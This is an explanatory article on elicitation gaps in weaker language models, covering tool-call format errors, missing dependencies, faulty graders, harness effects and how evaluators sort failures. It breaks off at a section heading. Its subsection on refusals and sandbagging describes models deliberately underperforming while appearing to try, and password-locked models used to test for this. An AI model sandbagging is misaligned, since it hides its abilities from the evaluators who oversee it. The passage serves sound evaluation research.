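# Elicitation gaps in weaker language models: output format, environment setup and hidden reasoning ability

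## What an agent must get right besides the reasoning

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. People use agents to write software, edit documents and analyse data, and models differ widely in how well they do this. Weaker models often fail because of problems that look unrelated to reasoning, such as a missing bracket, a wrong file name or a program that nobody had installed. Researchers therefore distinguish the score a model gets on a test from the score it can reach with better prompts, tools or training, and call the difference the *elicitation gap*.

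Suppose a workbook called `orders.xlsx` lists a shop's four orders for March, which came to 120, 80, 100 and 60 dollars, followed by a row with their total, 360. An agent has to work out the average order value, which is 90, and save it as a number under the name `average` in a file called `answer.json`. A person with a spreadsheet program needs perhaps half a minute. An agent goes through about six steps, and only some of them require much thought.

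### The loop, step by step

Nearly all the work of reading the task is reasoning. The model has to recognize that the average is the sum of the orders divided by their number, and that the total row is not an order. A model that counts the total row as an order adds 360 to the sum, divides by five and gets 144. The file name and the word `average` require no inference, but the model has to keep them unchanged until the end of the run.

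The agent must next choose a tool. A language model cannot open a file itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it writes a request that other software carries out. That software, called the *harness*, also gives the model its instructions and tools and returns the results. Some harnesses come with dozens of tools and long documentation. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkVM*, a study of how to adapt instructions to different models, built a minimal one with three tools, for reading files, writing files and running commands. To read an `.xlsx` file with these tools, the model needs to know that the file is a compressed archive, which a plain text reader would show as gibberish, and that a short Python script will work better. The model must also pick a tool that exists. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, found that weaker models tried to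 call `xlsx`, a file format, as if it were a tool.

The model then asks the harness to run a tool by writing a *tool call*, a message in a fixed format. The format is usually JSON, which puts names and values in pairs between braces, as in `{"command": "python average.py"}`. A *schema* specifies which fields the message must contain and their types. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the schema for a weather tool requires a location and a unit, permits only `celsius` or `fahrenheit` as the unit, and allows no other fields. A call with the unit `C` breaks the schema, though a human reader would understand it. This step is almost purely a matter of form, and software can handle part of it. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the arguments fit a supported schema. The usual method is constrained decoding, which blocks any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. A call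 that fits its schema can still name a script that does not exist.

The harness then runs the code, and the outcome depends on what software is installed on the machine. Python has no built-in command for reading an Excel workbook, so most scripts load a *package*, a bundle of code that other people have written for the purpose. That package may need others in turn. Anything a program needs in order to run is called a *dependency*. If one is missing, the script stops before it adds up any orders.

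Yang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.6-flash, a small model from Alibaba, had to fill a workbook of protein measurements with formulas. It wrote all 160 formulas, then ran the recalculation command given in its instructions. The command failed with `python: command not found`, and the model ended its turn, although Python was available as `python3`. Because the checker read only calculated values and the formulas had never been calculated, the run failed three of six tests. In another run, with differently worded instructions, the same model met the same error, tried `python3`, and then found in a final check that one of its lookups was two columns off. It corrected the lookup and passed all six tests. These are single runs, but they show that an environment error can hide a second mistake.

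Reading the result requires reasoning again. If the script prints an average of 144, the model can notice that this is impossible because no order exceeded 120. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the runs of stronger and weaker agents by sorting each step into setup, execution, validation, recovery from an error, output or "other". In one spreadsheet task, GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, validated its work only by noting that the recalculation had raised no errors. It did not reopen the workbook to look at the cells it had changed.

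An agent can fail even at saving its answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B, another small Alibaba model, repeatedly failed a cost-tracking task by writing correct or nearly correct formulas into the wrong cells, in one case over a label. It is debatable whether this is an error of form, since finding the right cell requires understanding the sheet's layout. The distinction between reasoning and delivery is useful, but a single step can involve both.

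### Skill files

Developers often give an agent a *skill*, a package of written help for a type of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines an open format in which a skill is a folder with a file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with the skill's name and a description (at most 1,024 characters) of what it does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. To save space, the agent starts with only the names and descriptions of its skills, loads the full instructions when it picks one, and opens the other files only when it needs them.

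A spreadsheet skill for the March orders might name the package to use, warn about total rows and include a script that recalculates formulas. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses a PDF skill as its example, explaining that Claude already understands PDFs well but has limited means of manipulating them, for instance to fill in a form. Many skills serve a similar purpose. Chen and colleagues sorted 15,063 skills with more than 100 downloads each and found that 52% mainly document how to operate a tool, 28% prescribe a workflow, and 20% guide the writing of content or code.

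A skill also requires the agent to follow its instructions, find its scripts and have their dependencies in place. The skill format has an optional field for environment requirements, but according to the specification, most skills do not need it. Lan and colleagues report that people increasingly write and test skills on the strongest models, which silently fill in steps that the text leaves out.

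### Which models count as weaker

Whether a model counts as "weaker" depends on the tasks and on which models it is compared with. Yang and colleagues grouped seven models by their scores without skills. They classed Gemma-4-E4B (a small open model from Google), Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-flash as weak, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderate, and GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5 as frontier models. Lan and colleagues treated GPT-5.4-mini as the weak agent because they compared it with the full GPT-5.4. The frontier also changes over time, and OpenAI already writes much of its sample code for GPT-6 Astra.

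The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Lan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, without giving them a skill, on edits to real spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), numerical questions about old US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA) and data-analysis questions about plain tables (DABench).

| Tasks passed, no skill (%) | SpreadsheetBench | OfficeQA | DABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 52.9 | 82.0 |
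| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 17.1 | 74.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini trails GPT-5.4 by about 7 points when it has to analyse a table and report an answer, and by more than 43 when it has to return a correctly edited workbook. This is only weak evidence that the weaker model's main difficulty is producing output in the required form, because the two tests also differ in many other ways, including how hard the requests are to understand.

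People deploy weaker models because they cost less, answer faster and run on less powerful hardware. The savings add up in an agent, which calls its model at every turn of the loop. OpenAI, for example, bills for the tool definitions in each request as input. A company with thousands of routine spreadsheets to process may well prefer a small model that works most of the time, provided it can find out why the model sometimes fails.

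### How a run gets its score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *grader* as the logic that scores a run. A grader can examine the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state in which the agent left the machine. The distinction matters because an agent can report that it has saved a file when no file exists. The grader may be code, another language model or a person. Yang and colleagues' three sets of tasks use both automatic kinds, code and language models. In one set, the grader runs fixed tests on the output. In another, it opens the finished document and inspects its contents. In the third, a language model marks the work against a list of criteria.

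A few lines of code could grade the March orders task. They would open `answer.json`, look up `average`, compare the value with 90 and award one point or none. Suppose the agent computes 90 but saves the sentence "The average order value is 90 dollars." The code cannot parse this as JSON and awards zero. It also awards zero if the agent names the file `result.json`. Such code checks only the saved value and has no access to what the model worked out. Developers accept this rigidity because these graders are fast, cheap to run and consistent. The zero is also often fair, since a payroll or accounting program that reads the file could not have used the sentence either.

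A single formatting error can reduce an agent's score to zero. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, the same workday-scheduling task and the same skill in two harnesses. It scored 100 in their minimal harness and 0 in OpenCode, a fuller one, where one malformed JSON key made the whole output unreadable. The researchers attribute the error to the longer instructions that OpenCode puts before the task.

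Sometimes the test is at fault. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, that asked for a script without giving a file path, although the grader looked for it at one particular path. Spreadsheet tasks are prone to this problem because they can have many correct answers. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) gives the example of total revenue by region, which can be a pivot table, a formula or a few typed numbers.

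In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) found that SpreadsheetBench's grader can fail correct formulas because it recalculates them with a free spreadsheet engine that lacks some modern Excel functions. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini had to list the entries beginning with "PK" in nine cells. Its formula used the AGGREGATE function, and the grader's engine returned nine blanks, so the model scored 0 out of 9. A full spreadsheet engine produced all nine correct values from the same file. Across their runs with skills, 663 failed outputs had a formula in the graded cells. When recalculated with the full engine, 226 of these (34%) were correct, 396 were wrong, and 41 could not be evaluated.

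The correction raises some models' scores far more than others'. GPT-5.4-mini rose from about 67% to between 78% and 79%, depending on which skills it had, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from about 81% to 85%. The grader caused more than half of the apparent gap between them. The comparison is imperfect because each model ran in a different harness, and because Tank and Nama regraded only failures, which meant the scores could not fall. Most of the formulas marked as failures were in fact wrong.

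Bad grading can lower strong models' scores too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed the grading and the tasks and moved it to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is probably broken. That inference is much less safe for a weaker model, because the task may be too hard for it.

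Suppose three weaker models try the March orders task and all score zero. One saved a correctly formatted file with the wrong number, 144. Another computed the right number, 90, but saved a sentence instead of the required format. The third wrote a script that stopped at a missing package, so nobody knows what number it would have printed. Chen and colleagues believe that on most agent tasks weaker models can handle the logic but fall short on "non-logical aspects" such as complex JSON and dependencies. They infer this from the gains weaker models make when somebody adapts their skills. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested 20 agents on building financial workbooks, suggests the opposite. Most of the numerical errors there came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Those tasks are far harder than computing an average, and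 the best agent passed only 16% of them, so both findings may be right for the tasks they cover. It remains unclear which part of a task a weaker model failed at when all we have is a score of zero.

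## What an elicitation gap is and how it differs from missing ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what somebody does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material can fail an exam out of anxiety, and one who knows none of it can pass by cheating. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and researchers now apply it to language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates it without assuming that a model knows things in the way a person does. The paper defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

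Nobody can test a model under ideal conditions, so other definitions use a range of actual ones. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over many similar questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The capability is latent if prompting, or a small change to the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a compute limit and a minimum success rate, so that a lucky guess does not count. Under a definition that combines these ideas, a model's *capability* at a type of task is the best average score it can reach within a stated range of set-ups, and its *performance* is its score in one of them.

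### The gap as a formula

Let *c* stand for a complete set-up, meaning the prompt, the tools, the harness and any extra training, and let *s(c)* be the model's average score in that set-up over many runs. The evaluator tested the model in set-up *c₀*. Let *C* be the set of set-ups that count as fair, and *B* the budget in money, tokens or staff time. The elicitation gap is then

*G(C, B)* = max *s(c)* − *s(c₀)*,

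where the maximum covers every *c* in *C* that costs no more than *B*. If *C* includes the original set-up, the gap cannot be negative. Adding set-ups or money can enlarge it but never shrink it.

The gap can be calculated only once *C* and *B* are specified. Suppose a small model passes the March orders task in 40 runs out of 100. A clearer prompt raises this to 60, installing the missing package as well raises it to 75, and training on a few hundred similar workbooks raises it to 95. The gap is 20, 35 or 55 points, depending on which of these changes *C* allows. A prompt that contained the answer (90) would raise the score to 100, so *C* must exclude set-ups that give the model the solution. Whether *C* should allow training is less clear, because training can teach a model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

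METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measured the effect of such changes on GPT-4. It used 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and estimation problems, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. The raw version of GPT-4, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, solved 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same simple harness. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%. The gap is about 33 points from the raw model and 8 points from the released one, though the 8-point difference was not statistically significant.

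The gain from OpenAI's training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. The measured gain from training may be somewhat inflated, because METR chose tasks whose difficulty suited these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

### Why extra demands may cost smaller models more

The idea that test formats hide the abilities of weaker models in particular goes back to *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024). Hu and Frank borrowed it from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. An *auxiliary demand* is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, wrapping sums in a story adds an auxiliary demand to an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers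 makes the arithmetic itself harder.

An earlier paper, Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), offered a way to lower the demands. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can check whether it gives a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" without asking it anything. Hu and Levy suggested treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

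Hu and Frank tested four abilities, each in a demanding format and an easier one. They used 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Ability | Demanding format | Easier format | Did size change the effect of format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy: continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
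| Reflection: resist a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In one reflection problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

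Models generally did better in the easier format. The difference, which Hu and Frank call the *demand gap*, tended to shrink as models grew, except in the Pythia family, where it stayed roughly flat across sizes. They also tested ten successive versions of one model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training on analogy and word prediction, and the gap shrank as training progressed.

The evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others. Listing the possible answers helps a model with content as well as form. A model that guesses between two listed answers is right half the time, but it will seldom write the right answer unaided, so it can show a demand gap without any hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because both formats present the same two sentences, but its result is only just significant.

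*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) extended the idea to a memory test in which the model must say whether the current item matches the one two or three places back. Other researchers had attributed GPT-3.5's poor scores to limited working memory. Hu and Lewis tested a range of open models and traced the failures at least partly to misunderstanding the task or losing track of the instructions. Understanding the task is an auxiliary demand in a memory test, but it is part of an office agent's job.

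*Caliper* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, correctly answered 63% of a set of questions about cause and effect when asked directly, but only 17% when the prompt called for step-by-step causal reasoning. About 70% of its answers to the second prompt were invalid, meaning the grader could not use them. Roughly 56% of the valid answers were right, so most of the drop came from the invalid ones.

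The largest follow-up, Chen and Jumelet's *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), compared the two kinds of grammar test in 101 languages. In the languages with the most text online, such as English and Spanish, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 23 points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 4 in the 27-billion one, as Hu and Frank would predict. In the languages with the least text, the gap stayed at 4 or 5 points because the models were close to guessing even in the easier format, so there was little ability for the harder format to miss. Averaged over all the languages, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 6 points *better* when asked outright. A weaker model may therefore have some ability that its poor score doesn't show, but its weakness alone isn't evidence that it does.

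### Sorting failures by how easily they can be fixed

Evaluators can rarely test an agent by comparing two output formats, so they have to work from failed runs. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation sort failures into three classes. *Spurious* failures have little to do with underlying ability, and a little training, a better harness or a bug fix can remove them on nearly any set of tasks. METR's examples include a harness that cuts off the instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that cannot follow simple formatting. *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a technical concept or loses track of its goal. *Tradeoff* failures have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, telling an agent to check its work less may keep it from running out of tokens but cause it to miss errors.

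The evaluator first works on a set of practice tasks, fixing spurious failures and making an honest attempt to fix real ones, and then runs the agent on separate test tasks. The evaluator may still correct spurious failures on the test tasks by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the failure and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success, but may not correct real failures. To distinguish the two, METR asks whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct the mistake, and whether the same mistake recurs in the same direction.

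Misclassifying failures can bias the result either way, as METR warns. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 through bad formatting and fails 30 through bad reasoning. An evaluator would report 40% if they counted the formatting failures as real failures, or 70% if they counted them as passes. But if 10 of the badly formatted files also contained a wrong number, the right figure is 60%, so the first estimate is 20 points too low and the second is 10 points too high. Rerunning the tasks is safer than counting them as passes, because one error can hide another, as in Yang and colleagues' protein workbook. METR describes its classes as informed guesses and had not tested whether they behave as expected.

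The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to standardize this work. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for researchers, who set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers from leaking into training. They also look for glaring failures, try the available prompting techniques, and report the attempts that did not help along with those that did. The institute considers the norms for more intuitive parts of the work, such as building a good harness, to be still developing.

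UK AISI also examined the reasons for its own pass rates. Its researchers gave nine models 71 cybersecurity puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Each model tried each puzzle ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. The newest models from the two developers solved 55% of the puzzles at least once. An older model, labelled B4, did nothing but refuse in about 30% of its attempts. It typically sent its apology through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times across its 710 attempts.

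Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness expected a call in every one. Two of them, along with a model from the other developer, tended to write long messages of resignation as a task went on. The software could parse nearly all the calls the models did make, so the problem was missing calls. The researchers did not rerun the puzzles with these problems fixed. They concluded that B4 might have scored much higher but could not say how many puzzles the models would have solved.

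### Refusals, sandbagging, bad luck and broken tests

B4's refusals would count toward its gap in the formula if *C* included training that removes them. They still differ from a failure to deliver, because a refusing model has not attempted the task and its developer may have wanted it to refuse. Evaluators can usually find refusals by searching the transcripts for stock phrases, as UK AISI did.

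Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to find because the model appears to be trying. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that better prompts may not expose it. Training can remove it, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the people or software grading them can recognise a poor effort. One warning sign is a model that fails easy problems while solving harder ones of the same kind. An agent that keeps using a wrong file path could produce the same pattern, so an evaluator would have to read the records of its runs to find the cause. METR suggests testing an evaluation on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable until it sees a password. A good evaluation should recover the hidden ability without the password.

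Checking for bad luck only requires repeating the task. Models choose their words partly at random, and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time will fail three runs in a row about once in 16 tries. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis. Both scores in the subtraction must also count attempts the same way. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, so comparing one attempt with the best of ten would create a large gap without any change to the prompt or tools. Ten attempts are a fair part of *C* only if something can pick out the successful one. The flag checker does this for cybersecurity puzzles, but a company's monthly report has none.

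A faulty test, such as the spreadsheet grader that rejected correct formulas in Tank and Nama's study, is a measurement problem. Fixing it can raise a score without any change to the model, its prompt or its tools. The evaluator should correct the grader before computing either score in the formula.

### The repair-only test

Chen and colleagues, who built SkVM, attribute many failures of weaker models to "non-logical aspects". More precisely, a failure is non-logical if the run would succeed with a helper who repairs only its form and surroundings. The helper can close a bracket, correct a path or install a package, and then let the agent carry on, but cannot change a number or a formula, choose a method, or hint that something is wrong.

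The test gives a clear answer for two of the three failed attempts at the March orders. The helper can move the 90 from its sentence into proper JSON, so that run passes. The helper can't change the 144, so that run still fails. For the third, the helper has to install the missing package and run the script to find out whether it prints 90.

The results depend greatly on how much the helper may do. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more generous version, run on 12 models that take images and video as well as text. The researchers split complex tasks into steps and gave the models the correct answers to all but the last, such as where the camera stood. Average scores on the steps that required higher-level reasoning rose from 41% to 72%. Many apparent reasoning failures had therefore started as perception failures. But the models were given part of the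 solution, so the gain does not show that they had already worked it out and merely failed to deliver it.

The helper can repair the form of an answer only when the task statement and the agent's own output leave one way to do it. If the agent saves `{"averge": 90}`, the helper corrects the misspelled JSON key and the run passes. If the file instead contains `averge_1` with the value 90 and `averge_2` with 144, the helper would have to choose between them, and so decide the content of the answer.

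The two tests give different results when an agent skips checking its result. METR lists this as a spurious failure, provided the agent had tokens to spare, because a reminder in the prompt can fix it. The repair-only helper is not allowed to give that reminder, since the agent has to decide for itself to check, and noticing that an average of 144 is impossible requires thought about the orders. The failure is therefore part of the elicitation gap but is still a logical failure. If the agent had tried to check its work and the recalculation program was missing, the helper could install the program, and the failure would count as non-logical.

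In a version conflict, two packages need different versions of a third. For the March orders, the helper can install a set of versions that work together, and if the model then succeeds, the original failure counts as non-logical, even though finding that set can take a good deal of reasoning about error messages. If the task is to get an old program running again, resolving the conflict is the task itself, so the helper must leave it alone. Similarly, a demand is auxiliary in Hu and Frank's sense only in relation to the ability the test is supposed to measure. "Non-logical" is thus a slightly misleading name for work that may need plenty of logic but lies outside the task's purpose.

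A rescue by this helper is better evidence of ability than a higher score after rewriting a skill, because the rewritten skill can also specify which formula to use. But a rescue shows only that the rest of that run was sound.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the harness alone can change a model's score. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and run code. Starace ran five models in three harnesses. The first used ReAct, the standard loop of alternating thinking and acting. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. A fault in Anthropic's interface cut short some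 of the Claude runs, so the table gives the results for the harder questions twice, once excluding those runs and once counting them as failures.

| Model | Easier questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
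| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus answered 56% of the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Part of this difference may come from the tools, because the ReAct harness had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor. The other two harnesses had the same tools as each other. Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, scored 23% on the easier questions when it had to plan everything in advance, clearly worse than in either of the other harnesses.

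Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the widest gap after the faulty runs were excluded. Hu and Frank's finding about small models does not fully apply to agents, because a strong model can also perform much worse in the wrong harness when the task is hard enough.

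Training can make a model dependent on one harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared several models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, which its developers had trained on runs from a harness called OpenHands, had a reported score of 52.6% in that harness. It scored 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read its tool calls and most runs contained no usable action. The original Qwen3-32B, without this training, scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 18.4% in OpenCode. The trained model therefore looks much better than the original if tested only in OpenHands, but much worse if tested only in OpenCode.

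Published results often omit the details needed to interpret them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic evaluations and found that only about 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. It argues that a claim about a model's capability, if reported without the test set-up, is a claim about only one test configuration.

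The omission matters most when somebody cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe. A company that wants a small model for its spreadsheets needs to know only what the model can do in the company's own harness, with the staff time available. But a claim that a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack depends on the best score that any likely attacker could get from it. Trying more set-ups cannot confirm that claim on its own, because the best result so far shows only that the model can do at least that well. METR therefore recommends adding a safety margin for improvements that people might make after the test.

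Redwood Research proposes comparing the testers with the attackers they represent. If a hundred full-time contractors fail to get dangerous help from a model, that is some evidence that a lone terrorist with less skill and time would fail too. It is much weaker evidence if the model's weights are public, because a developer cannot match the whole research community or test methods that community may later invent. If the weights stay secure on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as prompting, training and harnesses improve, and respond if the score rises.

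## Malformed and missing tool calls

An agent acts only through tool calls, so a model that writes bad ones will score badly however well it reasons. But bad reasoning also causes some bad calls, so the number of failed calls does not show how much the score understates the model's reasoning ability.

### Four ways a call can fail

Suppose the harness offers a tool that reads rows from a workbook. Its schema requires a string for the file name and an integer for the last row to read. In the March workbook, row 1 holds the headings, rows 2 to 5 hold the four orders, and row 6 holds their total. The correct call is `{"file": "orders.xlsx", "last_row": 5}`.

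| Failure | What the model writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Text that does not parse | `{"file": "orders.xlsx", "last_row": 5` | The harness cannot read the call |
| Valid JSON that breaks the schema | `{"file": "orders.xlsx", "last_row": "five"}` | The harness rejects the call |
| Correct structure, wrong value | `{"file": "orders.xlsx", "last_row": 6}` | The tool returns the total along with the orders |
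| No call | "I will read the orders in rows 2 to 5." | Nothing runs |

The missing brace and the word "five" both hide sound reasoning, since the model evidently knew where the orders end. The helper from the repair-only test could fix either error. Other schema errors are harder to interpret. For example, if the model leaves out `last_row`, nobody can tell whether it had worked out the number.

The call with row 6 probably reflects bad reasoning, because a model that mistakes the total for an order will go on to compute an average of 144. It is also the most dangerous of the four calls, because the tool runs normally and returns no error. A wrong value can also be a copying error, such as `order.xlsx`, but then the tool reports that the file does not exist and the agent can try to correct itself.

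A missing call is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the format, decided that it needed no tool, or refused the task. In the table, the model's sentence names the right rows, so its reasoning is visible. A model that skips the call and guesses an average shows no such reasoning.

Chen and colleagues describe a case of well-formed calls with mistaken content. A skill for making slides recommended PptxGenJS, a library that other programs load. Devstral-small, a small model from the French company Mistral, treated it as a command-line program and repeatedly ran commands that could not work. Without the skill, the model chose a different library and scored 95. The model could make slides but misinterpreted the skill's instructions, and checking the format of its calls would not have caught the error.

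### How often models make each error

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues set out to provide a standard test of whether models can call functions in response to users' requests. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 750 of BFCL's single-call tasks to 18 open models and sorted the errors. The table shows eight of the models, and its column for broken schemas combines missing fields, invented names and values of the wrong type.

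| Model (billions of parameters) | Correct (%) | Does not parse (%) | Breaks schema (%) | Wrong value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 14 | 52 | 30 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8) | 80 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8) | 53 | 2 | 38 | 7 |
| Hermes 3 (8) | 84 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 89 | under 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Granite Code (20) | 58 | 32 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct (70) | 89 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
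| Watt-tool (70) | 91 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the smallest model's failures are formatting errors. Above that size, training seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Hermes 3 come from the same base model, but Hermes 3 had extra training in tool use and violated the schema about a quarter as often. Granite Code, with 20 billion parameters, wrote far more unparseable calls than any of the 8-billion-parameter models.

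Gemma's rate of wrong values, 4%, is comparable to the other models' only because so few of its calls had the correct form. Among those that did, 21% had a wrong value, compared with 6% for Qwen3. Perfect formatting would raise Gemma's score a great deal but probably still leave it below Qwen3's. The comparison is rough, since Gemma may have managed the format on easier tasks.

*Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on tool calls that required almost no reasoning. Each of the 100 prompts named the tool and listed every value, so the model only had to copy them into JSON. Each model answered every prompt twice, once by always choosing the most probable token and once by sampling at random. Of the 1,000 replies, 658 failed. In 89% of those failures, the software could not recover any JSON, while only three failures were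 due to wrong values.

Even the successes depended on a lenient harness, which stripped formatting marks and kept only the text between the first and last braces. Without this, only five of the 1,000 replies would have parsed. Some of the models had no training in following instructions, so the result is weak evidence about small models trained to call tools.

Missing calls can be common even when malformed ones are absent. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025), BgGPT-2.6B, a small Bulgarian model, failed to make a required call in 60 test cases, half of the test. Further training cut the number of missing calls to 12. None of the models tested wrote malformed JSON, and after training the most common error was a wrong parameter.

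These tests mostly require one call at a time. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on the leaderboard's simpler calls and still fail the multi-turn tasks.

### Why small error rates matter in long runs

Suppose an agent's reasoning is sound on a share *r* of tasks, each of its calls is valid with probability *v*, and a task takes *n* calls. If one invalid call ruins the run, the chance of success is

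*r* × *vⁿ*.

If a model reasons soundly on 80% of tasks and each task needs 20 calls that are each valid 97% of the time, its expected success rate is 0.80 × 0.97²⁰, or about 44%. If the harness allows one retry per call and retries are independent, each call succeeds with probability 1 − 0.03², or 0.9991.

| Validity of each call | Success with 20 calls | Success with 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 44% | 17% |
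| 99.5% | 72% | 62% |
| 97%, with one independent retry | 79% | 76% |

Two models that reason equally well can therefore score 44% and 72% because their rates of valid tool calls differ by 2.5 percentage points, a gap that would barely show in a test of single calls.

Errors cluster in practice, but the calculation assumes that they occur at random, regardless of the task, the tool or the quality of the reasoning. When Shahriar and Mastoi had Qwen2.5-1.5B always choose the most probable token, it passed every calculation, email and to-do prompt but failed all 20 weather prompts. Repeating a weather prompt unchanged would have produced the same broken reply. Random sampling raised the model's weather score to 70% but cut the overall score of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B from 72% to 32%.

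When invalid calls cluster in certain tasks, long runs can succeed more often than the formula predicts, but retries help less. Suppose 3% of tasks involve a tool that the model can never call correctly, and its calls on all other tasks are valid. If every task has the same number of calls, the average validity is still 97%. The agent succeeds on about 78% of tasks (0.80 × 0.97), and retrying the invalid calls doesn't raise that rate.

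The number of calls also depends on the model. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with the much larger Qwen3-235B and found that the smaller model called tools more often but succeeded less. It relied on simpler or redundant functions, and its calls often failed when they ran.

Reasoning and validity may not be independent either. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) reports that, for most models, runs with more tool-call errors were less likely to succeed, and attributes this to models misunderstanding their tools. Hard tasks could also cause both the errors and the failures. In either case, fixing the calls would recover less than the formula suggests.

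### What constrained decoding can guarantee

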